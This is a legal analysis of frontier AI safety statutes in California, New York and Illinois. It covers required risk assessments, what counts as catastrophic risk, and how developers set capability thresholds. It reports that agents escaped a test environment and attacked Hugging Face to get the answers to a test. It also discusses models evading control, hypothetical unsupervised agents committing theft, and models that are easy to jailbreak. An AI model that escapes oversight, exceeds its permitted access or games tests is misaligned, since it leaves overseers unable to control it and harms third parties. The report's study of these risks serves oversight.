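# State-required assessments of whether frontier AI models help with weapons or crime, and reporting to attorneys general

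## What the state laws require and whom they cover

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that require the largest AI developers to assess how dangerous a new model could be and to publish a summary of the results by the time they release it. The assessments cover whether a model could give someone expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no human supervising it, or evade its developer's or user's control. Under the laws, such a danger is a *catastrophic risk* if a single incident could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage to property. Developers must also report serious incidents to state offices, and each state's attorney general enforces these duties.

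Of the three state laws, only California's is in force as of December 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, became the model for the New York and Illinois laws. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a differently worded bill in December 2025. On 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws* (2026), she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended version, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that it takes effect in two stages. Most provisions begin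 on 1 January 2027. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor begin on 1 January 2028.

Another law firm's note, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the three laws as versions of "the same core regulatory template", which is fair because their definitions match almost word for word.

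A *capability assessment* measures what a model can do, rather than what its safeguards let an ordinary user obtain. For weapons, it usually measures *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the other resources available to them. The result depends on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into prompts, tools and extra training to bring out the model's full ability, because a badly prompted model looks weaker than it is. The developer then compares the result with a *capability threshold*, a level of ability, set in advance, that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. The developer may also bring in a *third-party evaluator*, an outside body that tests the model. An auditor, by contrast, checks whether the developer complied with the law.

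### The origin in "trust but verify"

Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The same month he asked three senior scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, for advice on governing generative AI. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025), found the industry systematically opaque in key areas and proposed a "trust but verify" approach. Developers would publish information about their systems and safety practices, and outsiders would have some means of checking it, through third-party evaluation, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful events after release.

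The report took no position on any particular bill, but the legislature cited it in the findings that open SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), described the bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations and as "much narrower than its predecessor".

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a later study of how to put California's SB 53 into effect, describes the law's reasoning as a response to limited evidence. Legislators who act early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. Companies design the risk practices and disclose the basis for them, because they hold most of the technical expertise, and public bodies check their claims.

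### How the duty to assess arises

Under the three laws, the obligation to assess a model comes from three duties that work together: to publish a safety framework, to comply with it, and to publish a report when the model is released. Every frontier developer owes a basic version of the release report, but only large developers need a framework and must summarise their risk assessments in the report. None of the laws lists required experiments, sets a pass mark or requires a minimum number of testers. Bommasani and colleagues had remarked on "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation", which is a decent reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, where they would date quickly.

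A large developer must publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document that says how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. California lists ten topics that the framework has to address. Several of them bear directly on assessment:

- how the developer defines capability thresholds and assesses whether a model has reached them
- how it applies safeguards on the basis of those assessments
- how it reviews both before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company
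- how it uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards

The remaining topics include securing unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), handling incidents, and risks from the company's internal use of its models. The New York and Illinois laws have the same ten topics.

The statute, as reproduced by AGORA, also requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" the framework, which makes the developer's own commitments legally binding. For example, a framework might say that before every release a team of biologists will measure how much the model helps novices plan laboratory work, and that the company will hold back any model above a stated level. If the company then released a model without running the study, it would break state law, even though no statute specifically requires that study.

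The developer must then publish a *transparency report* on the model by the time of its release. A large developer must summarise in it the assessments carried out under its framework, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to fulfil the framework. A system card, the technical document developers commonly publish with a new model, satisfies the requirement if it contains the same information. The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

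These requirements are mostly as demanding as the developer's own framework. There is a minimum, since a framework that described no thresholds and no way of assessing them would omit a listed topic. Beyond that, the developer sets its own standards, and it may lower them if it publishes the changed framework with a justification within 30 days. None of the three statutes forbids releasing a model that did badly in its assessment, unless the developer has promised in its framework to hold such a model back.

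New York's law goes a little further than those of California and Illinois. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while the other two require only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. A New York office can also write rules to implement the law and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so developers' duties could grow without a new act.

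Companies that supported the California law liked this looseness. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53 and has published a compliance framework under it, praised the law for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". The obvious objection is that developers can limit their obligations by promising little. The legislature answered, in effect, that the leading developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and that the problem was inconsistent and insufficient reporting across the industry. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, found that bills that mirrored industry practice became law while more demanding ones failed. The three laws require less than a testing standard would, but considerably more than a voluntary pledge. They mainly bar companies from quietly dropping a published safety practice or ignoring it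 in a hurried release.

Illinois's duty to publish a transparency report has no delayed start date, so it appears to begin when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. But the summaries in that report cover assessments conducted under the developer's framework, and Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. A developer could argue that it has nothing to summarise under Illinois law for the first year. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) places "many substantive compliance obligations" in 2028 but does not settle the point. This should matter little in practice, because California will already require both documents from a developer large enough for the Illinois law to cover.

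### What the developer, the agency and the attorney general each do

The developer itself chooses the assessment's tests, runs them or hires someone to run them, decides whether the model has reached a threshold, and writes the summary. It also sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

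California's Office of Emergency Services receives the internal-use summaries and the reports of *critical safety incidents*, four kinds of event defined in the statute that developers must report within set deadlines. The office must review the incident reports, and from 2027 it will produce a yearly account of them with names removed. The statute does not require it to check a published framework or approve a model. New York gives the equivalent work to an office within its Department of Financial Services. The Illinois General Assembly chose the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and it also requires developers to send incident reports to the attorney general.

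New York and Illinois have a requirement that resembles a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons. It contains nothing about what the model can do, so the agency cannot use it to judge the model's risks.

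In both states, the attorney general enforces the law by suing after a violation. New York allows a civil action against a large developer that fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. Illinois also allows one for failure to obtain the audit. Neither act lets private individuals sue. The civil penalties in both acts apply only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones have duties but no matching civil penalty.

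Illinois requires an independent party to check each year whether the developer has complied with the section on frameworks and transparency. The auditor needs experience with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. CSIS groups this audit with proposals for compulsory third-party evaluation of models, but the auditor does not have to test a model. None of the three states requires a developer to let an outsider test its models, only to disclose how far outsiders were involved.

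### The two coverage tests

A developer's duties depend on how much computing it used to train its models and on its revenue. Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters, and the number of arithmetic operations this takes is a rough measure of the model's scale. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

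| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Test | More than 10^26 training operations | More than $500 million in revenue last year, affiliates included |
| Publish | Basic transparency report: release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, a means of contact | Frontier AI framework, reviewed yearly; summaries of risk assessments and their results in the transparency report |
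| Report to the state | Critical safety incidents | Summaries of assessments of risk from internal use |
| Make no false statements about | Catastrophic risk and its management | Compliance with the framework |
| New York and Illinois only | | Disclosure statement and a share of administrative costs |
| Illinois only | | Yearly compliance audit from 2028; summaries in machine-readable form |

The computing total includes more than the original training run. Developers usually go on to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on narrower material, and to apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts at a task and the training process rewards the successful ones. All of that counts. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on the original training and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning:

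7 × 10^25 + 4 × 10^25 = 11 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

The two stages together exceed 10^26, so this is a frontier model, although neither stage exceeds that threshold alone. If the developer planned the second stage from the start, it probably became a frontier developer when training began, because the definition includes computing that a developer "intends to use".

The revenue test combines a developer's gross revenue with that of its affiliates, including a parent company that controls it. If a developer had $200 million in gross revenue last year and its controlling parent had $350 million, the combined $550 million makes it a large frontier developer, which must have a framework and publish summaries of its risk assessments. Without the parent, its transparency report could cover only matters such as languages and intended uses. Money from investors does not count as revenue, so a new,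 well-funded laboratory with few customers could train one of the largest models in the world and not have to publish risk assessment summaries until the year after its sales passed the threshold.

A company that slightly modifies another developer's finished frontier model is probably not a frontier developer in California or New York, since both definitions are based on the computing power the company itself has used or intends to use. The Illinois definition is shorter and leaves more room for argument. Giving a model to an outside evaluator does not count as deployment, so it does not require a transparency report. Using a model only within the company does not require one either, though the framework and the periodic summaries to the state cover that use. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research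 at accredited New York universities.

It is hard to tell from outside how many companies these laws cover. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that analysts put only a few models above the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to cross it soon. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI still listed only three, Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, with around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concluded from this list that the California law would in practice reach xAI and OpenAI. That looks too narrow, because Anthropic has no model among the three but describes itself as one of the frontier developers that the law concerns and has published the framework that it requires. Outside estimates of training computation are weak evidence of whether a developer is covered, and settling the question requires the developer's own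 records.

The measure also has a known weakness because the amount of computing is only a proxy for danger. The Carnegie Endowment pointed to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that fell below the threshold. Tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found these models far easier to hijack or to talk out of their safeguards than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. More efficient training would make computing a worse proxy, since the same ability would need fewer operations. Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and urged governments to be ready to replace the metric as well as the number. California has partly followed that advice by requiring its Department of Technology to report every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether the definitions need updating. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance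 that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify it. It can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to pass a new act to change the number.

### Connecticut and the remaining states

Connecticut enacted a broad AI law, Senate Bill 5, on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026). It borrows the computing and revenue tests of the other three state laws. Unlike them, it does not require developers to have safety frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026).

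The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) bars frontier developers from punishing staff responsible for assessing or managing severe risks for reporting information that they have reasonable cause to think reveals a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. By 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must also have an internal channel through which those staff can report such dangers anonymously. The act's definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons help and unsupervised crime by a model, but not a model evading control. The attorney general may seek court orders and up to $1,000 per violation. This part of the law does not require developers to test models for weapons help or publish anything about it.

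No other state appears to have enacted a comparable duty to assess and publish. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the states with frontier-AI oversight laws. Singer and colleagues, writing in November, name only New York and Illinois as having followed California. Similar bills were pending in Michigan and Massachusetts when CSIS closed its survey in June 2026.

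## What counts as expert-level weapons help or a crime by a model

The duties to assess, publish and report all depend on one term, *catastrophic risk*, so what a developer has to test depends on how it reads the definition. New York's original act had a different term, and the 2026 amendments, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), brought in California's, along with its requirements of a single incident and expert-level help. A risk is catastrophic under the three laws only if the answer to all five of these questions is yes:

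1. Is the risk foreseeable and material?
2. Would the developer's work on the model, or its storage, use or release of it, contribute materially to the harm?
3. Would the harm reach either threshold: over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage to property?
4. Would the harm come from a single incident?
5. In that incident, would the model be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or one of four listed crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control?

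Even then, one of three exclusions may apply. Short descriptions of the laws often omit some of these details. Fortune (2026), for example, gave the definition as "incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage", which leaves out serious injuries and would also cover a data centre fire that caused enough damage.

### Likelihood, cause and scale

A model can pose a catastrophic risk before anyone has been harmed. None of the acts defines "foreseeable". In negligence law, the word usually covers the general kind of harm a reasonable person would have anticipated, even if nobody could have predicted exactly how it would happen.

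California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reasons similarly in a November 2026 suit against OpenAI. In July, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws. The suit relies on other laws, but the same argument would work under this definition, because a developer whose own tests reveal a dangerous ability will struggle to call later harm from that ability unforeseeable.

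"Material" is harder to interpret. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 2,000 chance that its model will contribute to an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 50 deaths (100,000 ÷ 2,000), though by far the most likely outcome is no deaths. The developer could argue that this risk is not material because the definition already sets how large the harm must be, so "material" can only refer to probability, and 1 in 2,000 is small.

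An attorney general could reply that materiality normally depends on both probability and magnitude. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a securities case, the US Supreme Court weighed the probability of an uncertain event against its magnitude. The opening findings of California's act, in AGORA's copy, also refer to developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The attorney general's argument seems stronger, because a law about catastrophes would miss much of its purpose if it did not cover the rarest and worst ones.

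The model's contribution must also be material, but it need not be the main cause. A model's help in making a nerve agent can count even though the terrorist who releases it is more to blame. The New York Legislature preserved a developer's right to argue in court that another person or factor was responsible for the harm, but that right does not change the definition. The definition includes storing a model, so it also covers the risk that someone steals an unreleased model and misuses it.

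Deaths and serious injuries count toward the same total, so 20 deaths and 35 serious injuries make 55 and pass the threshold. Property damage is counted separately, so an attack that seriously injured 40 people and did $900 million of damage would meet neither threshold. None of the acts defines "serious injury".

Property includes intangible property, such as data or cryptocurrency, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. It is less clear whether lost earnings count. A cyberattack that shut down a payment network for a week could cost shops billions without destroying anything. An attorney general could argue that legislators would not have needed to exclude share losses if purely financial losses never counted. A developer could answer that a sale a shop never made is not property. It could add that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection at one point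 described the bill as covering damage to "rights in money or property", a broader phrase that is not in the enacted text.

### Expert-level help with a weapon

The acts do not define "expert-level assistance" either, and the phrase has at least three possible meanings. Each calls for a different experiment.

| Meaning | What testers would do | Result that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Help as good as an expert would give | Have specialists grade the model's advice alongside advice from human experts, without knowing which is which | The model's advice is as good as the experts' |
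| Help that only an expert could use | Give trained scientists a hard design or production problem, with and without the model | The model gets them past a problem that they could not otherwise solve |
| Help that lets a novice perform like an expert | Give untrained people harmless stand-ins for weapons work, with and without the model | Novices with the model come close to expert performance |

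The first meaning in the table fits the grammar best because "expert-level" describes the assistance, not the person who receives it. Its weakness is that expert-level advice may be useless to someone who lacks basic lab skills such as pipetting.

"Expert-level" help could mean help for experts only, since "level" sometimes refers to the audience, as in an expert-level chess course. This reading would focus testing on the people most able to build the worst weapons. But it would leave out untrained attackers, and the legislative record shows that California's legislators had them in mind. The committee's analysis describes an MIT classroom exercise in which students, within an hour, got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain to non-experts how to obtain them.

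The same analysis supports the novice reading more directly. The committee says each listed act would once "have required expert-level knowledge", and the danger is that a model now supplies it. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a summary on an online forum, accordingly shortens this part of the definition to "CBRN uplift", the usual abbreviation for the four types of weapon plus the word for added capability. But the committee's main example is a model guiding a user to manufacture a previously unknown pathogen, which most experts could not do either, so it is hard to read the phrase as covering only novices.

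A model can give expert-quality help without turning novices into experts. For example, virologists might rate a model's advice on growing a virus as equal to their own, while 40 novices who use the model do no better in the laboratory than 40 who use a search engine. A developer that adopted only the novice reading could report that this model does not provide the listed help, even if a trained microbiologist with bad intentions would find it very useful.

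It is probably better to read "expert-level" as describing the quality of the help, and to consider who could use that help under the earlier elements, foreseeable risk and material contribution. Grading would then show whether the model gives the kind of help the definition lists, and trials with novices and with trained people would show whether that help is likely to contribute to mass casualties. This takes more work than any one of the three experiments, but it does not require guessing which reading a court will choose.

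Under any reading, the weapon must be chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. This part of the definition doesn't cover expert help with a conventional truck bomb, even one that could kill 200 people.

### Crimes by a model acting alone

The crime part of the definition covers only conduct that the model itself engages in with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The conduct must be either a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Theft includes theft by false pretense, which means getting property by lying.

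The definition therefore excludes a person's use of a model to write scam emails or plan a killing, however much the model helped and however great the loss. The only assistance on the list is help with weapons, so "crime facilitation" would describe a broader law than the three states have passed. The Davis Wright Tremaine note overstates the list of crimes by including "fraud", which the statutes do not mention. Theft by false pretense covers many frauds but not all. For example, a model that evaded taxes or rigged a market would not obviously have stolen anything. The statutes also omit arson and manslaughter.

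The committee says it concentrates on autonomous conduct because models can work with little or no human prompting, and so could commit crimes in ways that earlier technologies could not. Human criminals have always had tools. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a model that lets one fraudster do the work of a thousand is also new, and its victims lose just as much as victims of a model acting alone.

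If a chatbot helped a gunman, the shooting would still be a human's crime, so the crime provision of the three frontier acts would not cover it, even with more than 50 casualties. Other laws may cover some of these harms. Florida sued OpenAI under product liability and deceptive trade practices law, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*, and Action News Jax reports that the complaint refers to two shootings.

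#### How much human involvement is too much

The most likely case is a person who gives an agent a criminal goal and walks away, which falls between a criminal who types every command and a model that nobody is watching. A developer could argue that choosing the target and starting the agent is human intervention, which makes the agent a tool. An attorney general could answer that oversight and supervision happen during the work, so starting the agent is neither. The word "meaningful" favours the attorney general's reading, as does the fact that the developer's reading would exclude almost every agent, since somebody nearly always starts one.

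The definition also doesn't specify whose oversight counts. If a gang approves each of its agent's thefts, the thefts are probably outside the definition, even though the gang's supervision protects nobody. A developer whose staff watch its agents and can stop them has a better claim to human oversight, but it would need to show that the staff can keep up, since a person approving 3,000 actions an hour is hardly supervising them.

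#### Criminal intent without a criminal

Most crimes require a particular state of mind as well as conduct. Killing is murder only if done with malice, roughly an intention to kill or a conscious disregard for life, and taking property is theft only if the taker meant to steal. Whether a model can intend anything is disputed. The acts avoid this question by counting conduct that would have been a crime if a human had done it, but they do not specify what the imagined human was thinking.

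If the hypothetical human is given only the model's outward acts, almost nothing would count as murder or theft, because those crimes require intent. Courts generally avoid readings that leave a provision with no effect. A more workable approach is to assume the human had the intention a jury would infer from the same acts, which avoids having to decide whether the model has a mind. For example, if an agent invents invoices, sends the payments through a chain of new accounts and deletes the records, a jury could easily convict a bookkeeper on the same evidence.

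Developers might prefer a stricter rule that requires proof, perhaps from the model's written reasoning, that the model itself was pursuing the theft. Their best argument is that software errors can look deliberate. This concern is fair, but the inference approach already addresses most of it, because a mistaken transfer by a model would not count as theft, just as a bookkeeper who sends money to the wrong account by mistake is not a thief. The stricter rule would also make the result depend on how fully a model writes down its reasoning.

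None of this affects cyberattacks, which the definition lists separately from conduct that would be a crime for a human. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers has carried out a cyberattack whether or not it "meant" any harm. But the acts do not define "cyberattack." The term surely covers breaking into a stranger's network but not a security test done with the owner's permission. An agent that strays from a permitted test into other systems is a harder case, though the owner of those systems would probably call it an attack.

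The acts also do not specify which criminal law applies. If each state applies its own, "assault" will have a different meaning in each. In California, it is an attempt to injure someone violently, and recklessness is not enough. In New York, recklessly injuring someone can be assault. In Illinois, assault means making someone reasonably fear an attack, and the injury itself is a different crime, battery. Illinois legislators seem unlikely to have wanted to cover the fear but not the injury, and a court would probably look for a way to avoid that result.

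#### Overlap with evading control

A model that evades the control of its developer or user is on the list even if it commits no crime. An agent that escapes from a test environment and breaks into another company's servers has both evaded control and committed a crime. An agent that robs a bank unsupervised, on its owner's instructions, has committed theft but has not evaded its user's control. Evading control also covers some accidents that the list of crimes misses, such as an escaped agent disabling a safety system without any sign of intent. If a model made and released a weapon entirely on its own, "assistance" would be an odd word for it, but killing people with the weapon would presumably count as murder.

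### What the exclusions remove

The most important exclusion is for information that the public could already find "in a substantially similar form" without a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). This follows a recommendation in the California report by Bommasani and colleagues, which the committee quotes. The report recommends focusing on the risk that models add beyond that of earlier technologies such as search engines.

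The words "substantially similar form" suggest that a model's answer is not public merely because each step appears in some published paper. A reader who would have to find 40 papers, notice which ones contradict each other and put the steps in order does not have anything much like a single clear set of instructions. The committee makes the same distinction when it contrasts a search engine, which can point to information about deadly pathogens, with a model that can synthesise it and guide the user. When a model looks at a photograph of a failed experiment and explains what went wrong, its answer is even less like published material. A developer has a strong argument that an answer is public if one textbook already contains the same instructions in the same order.

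The public source has to be something "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot excuse dangerous answers because a rival's chatbot gives them too. A developer that measures uplift against people who already have another company's model may find little difference even if its own model poses a catastrophic risk under the statute. The comparison group should have books and a search engine but no foundation model, which also rules out any AI-written answers that the search engine now puts at the top of its results.

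The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, such as lawful military use of a model. The exclusion does not mention state or foreign governments, or contractors, though contractors could argue that work done on an agency's orders is the agency's activity. Separately, California's act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract.

The remaining exclusion covers harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" without contributing materially. It adds little, since the definition already requires a material contribution, but it does settle simple cases. For example, if criminals build a model into a program that spreads ransomware, and the model only translates the menus, the damage does not count against the model.

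### Four cases

A man with no scientific training asks a model how to make a toxic gas and release it in a railway station. The model corrects his mistakes over several weeks, as a chemist would, and its advice is good enough to work. If the developer could have anticipated this, the risk almost certainly falls within the definition, because the help is expert-quality, it lets a novice do an expert's work, and a single release could seriously injure more than 50 people. The developer's best defence is that the recipe was already public, which might excuse providing the recipe but not correcting the man's mistakes for weeks.

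A gang might use a model to impersonate a pension fund's managers and persuade a clerk to transfer $1.2 billion, with the gang choosing the target, reading each draft and sending each message. The loss is large enough and comes from one incident, but the case falls outside the definition of a crime by a model because humans committed the theft with the model's help. The case would probably fall within the definition if the gang instead gave an agent a bank account and an instruction to "get as much as you can", then left it alone for a week.

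Suppose a town lets an AI agent run its water treatment plant unsupervised. The agent misreads a sensor and adds far too much chlorine, seriously injuring 80 people. This is probably not a catastrophic risk under the laws, even though it looks like the kind of disaster they exist to prevent. A human operator who made the same honest mistake would not be guilty of murder or assault, and the agent did not attack a computer system or evade anybody's control. If the agent had continued despite a series of alarms, a New York court might call the conduct reckless and therefore assault, while a California court might not.

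**The forty-dollar thefts.** An agent finds a way to take money from online accounts without setting off fraud alerts. Unsupervised, it takes $40 from each of 26 million people over four months:

26,000,000 × $40 = $1,040,000,000

The total exceeds $1 billion, and each taking would be theft if a human did it. The hardest question in the definition is whether the takings form "a single incident".

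The thefts arguably count as one incident because a single agent followed one plan and used the same method throughout. The California Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning for ordinary theft in *People v. Bailey* (1961), holding that a series of takings can amount to one grand theft if they follow one intention and one plan. California's act also supports this reading because it requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and automation makes it practical to steal small amounts from many people.

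The argument against combining these losses is that the word "single" has to exclude something. If a common cause were always enough to make many harms a single incident, the harms from any flaw in a widely used model would count as one incident, and a law about catastrophes would also cover ordinary consumer fraud. The *Bailey* rule concerns how prosecutors charge a defendant, and in *People v. Whitmer* (2014) the same court allowed separate convictions for separate thefts under one scheme. The 26 million victims lost their money on different days, and most would describe what happened to them as a small theft.

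The argument from the word "single" is slightly stronger when the thefts are spread over months than when they are close together. If the agent emptied the same accounts at one bank in one night, few people would hesitate to call it a single incident. A developer that leaves the slower thefts out of its assessment is relying heavily on the word "single", which is undefined.

### Rulings so far

As of December 2026, no court or agency appears to have interpreted the definition. California's act has been in force for less than a year, and the disputes so far have concerned other issues. In February, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the California law by not following its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

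The Hugging Face attack comes closest to a test case. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed signs that its agents had escaped and learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. If so, the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and also evaded control. The reported harm was far below the threshold, since Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets while trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

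The models may still have posed a catastrophic risk, because the definition covers harm that could foreseeably have followed. Agents that could break into Hugging Face might have been able to break into a hospital or a bank. But Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so the court may never have to decide whether the models posed such a risk.

New York's law is not yet in force. On 17 November, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state office that will administer the law could issue rules explaining terms such as "expert-level" and "single incident". In Illinois, the emergency management agency can recommend changes in yearly reports, the first due by January 2029. In California, the Department of Technology's annual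 review covers only the terms that determine which models and companies the law applies to, leaving the courts and the legislature to define "catastrophic risk".

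## Setting danger thresholds before testing begins

No experiment can show directly that a model poses a catastrophic risk. Testers can find out whether 40 students with a chatbot finish a laboratory task more often than 40 without one, but not whether releasing the chatbot will contribute to 50 deaths. A capability threshold connects test results to this kind of risk by specifying an ability that a test can detect.

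The developer should choose the threshold before it sees any results. A team that has already seen the results and has a launch date will be tempted to raise the threshold slightly. Medical researchers register their measure of success before a trial for the same reason.

### From the legal definition to a test

A developer starts with a threat scenario that specifies who is attempting what, and with which resources. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes the method most fully. Meta picks a catastrophic outcome, works back to the scenarios that could produce it, lists the abilities a model would need in order to contribute, and designs tests for those abilities. Meta includes an outcome only if testers can simulate a path to it and the harm would be both devastating and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning nobody could achieve it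 today without general-purpose AI.

A danger threshold depends as much on the assumed attacker as on the weapon. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the scenario for known weapons involves people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The scenario for novel weapons involves a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model could greatly improve the first group's chances of success without helping the second.

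The developer then looks for the steps at which help matters most. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) calls these bottlenecks and concentrates safeguards on them. Suppose an untrained group that wants to release a toxic gas has a 50% chance of obtaining the ingredients, then a 4% chance of making the gas, then a 50% chance of releasing it effectively:

0.50 × 0.04 × 0.50 = 0.01

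The plot succeeds 1% of the time. A model that guaranteed that the group obtained the ingredients would only double that figure. A model that raised the chance of making the gas from 4% to 12% would triple it, and that chance could rise further still. Testers should therefore spend most of their effort on whether a model helps make the gas.

Next comes the baseline, the resources that attackers would have without the model. Here the companies differ:

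- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) compares the model with a world "without generative AI".
- OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared.
- Anthropic, for novel weapons, gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Google DeepMind's baseline fits the state laws best, because those laws do not count other foundation models as public sources. Anthropic's baseline leaves out any help that 2023 models already gave. All three baselines have the advantage of being fixed. If a developer compared each model only with the previous one, five releases could each raise a novice's chance of success by two percentage points, for a total of ten, without any release crossing a five-point threshold.

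Finally, the developer sets the result that counts as crossing the threshold. OpenAI sets scores in advance on tests that approximate the real danger. A low score can help rule the danger out. After a high score, OpenAI gathers further evidence, such as expert testing, and then makes a "holistic judgment". OpenAI has also treated a model as having crossed the threshold when it could not rule that out. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones, so that a model does not pass a main threshold unnoticed between assessments.

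Anthropic commits to less, writing that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will be decisive. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that fixed tests may miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and that its best tests change often. These are good reasons to keep improving the tests, but without tests specified in advance, outsiders have no fixed result to hold the company to.

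### A worked example

Suppose ten groups a year attempt the gas attack, and each success kills or seriously injures 200 people. Suppose also that using the model raises each attempt's chance of success from 1% to 3%.

Without the model: 10 × 0.01 × 200 = 20 casualties a year

With the model: 10 × 0.03 × 200 = 60 casualties a year

The model adds 40 expected casualties a year. That figure is not comparable to the statutory threshold of 50 people, which applies to a single incident. Each successful attack in this example would cross that threshold. The model raises the chance of at least one successful attack in a year from about 10% (1 − 0.99^10) to about 26% (1 − 0.97^10).

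A developer can set a threshold by running the calculation backwards. If it will tolerate at most ten added casualties a year, the chance of success can rise by no more than 10 ÷ (10 × 200), or half a percentage point. With the other steps unchanged, the chance of making the gas can rise from 4% to at most 6%. In a trial with a harmless substitute, the threshold would then be a success rate 1.5 times that of the comparison group. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take roughly 1,900 people in each group, which helps explain why developers use cheaper tests instead.

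The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Added casualties a year |
|---|---|
| None | 10 × 0.02 × 200 = 40 |
| The model also inspires ten more groups to try | (20 × 0.03 × 200) − 20 = 100 |
| Each success harms 1,000 people | 10 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 200 |
| Safeguards keep nine of the ten groups from getting help | 1 × 0.02 × 200 = 4 |

In every row, novices with the model make the gas 12% of the time, compared with 4% without it. The same laboratory result is therefore consistent with either 4 or 200 added casualties a year.

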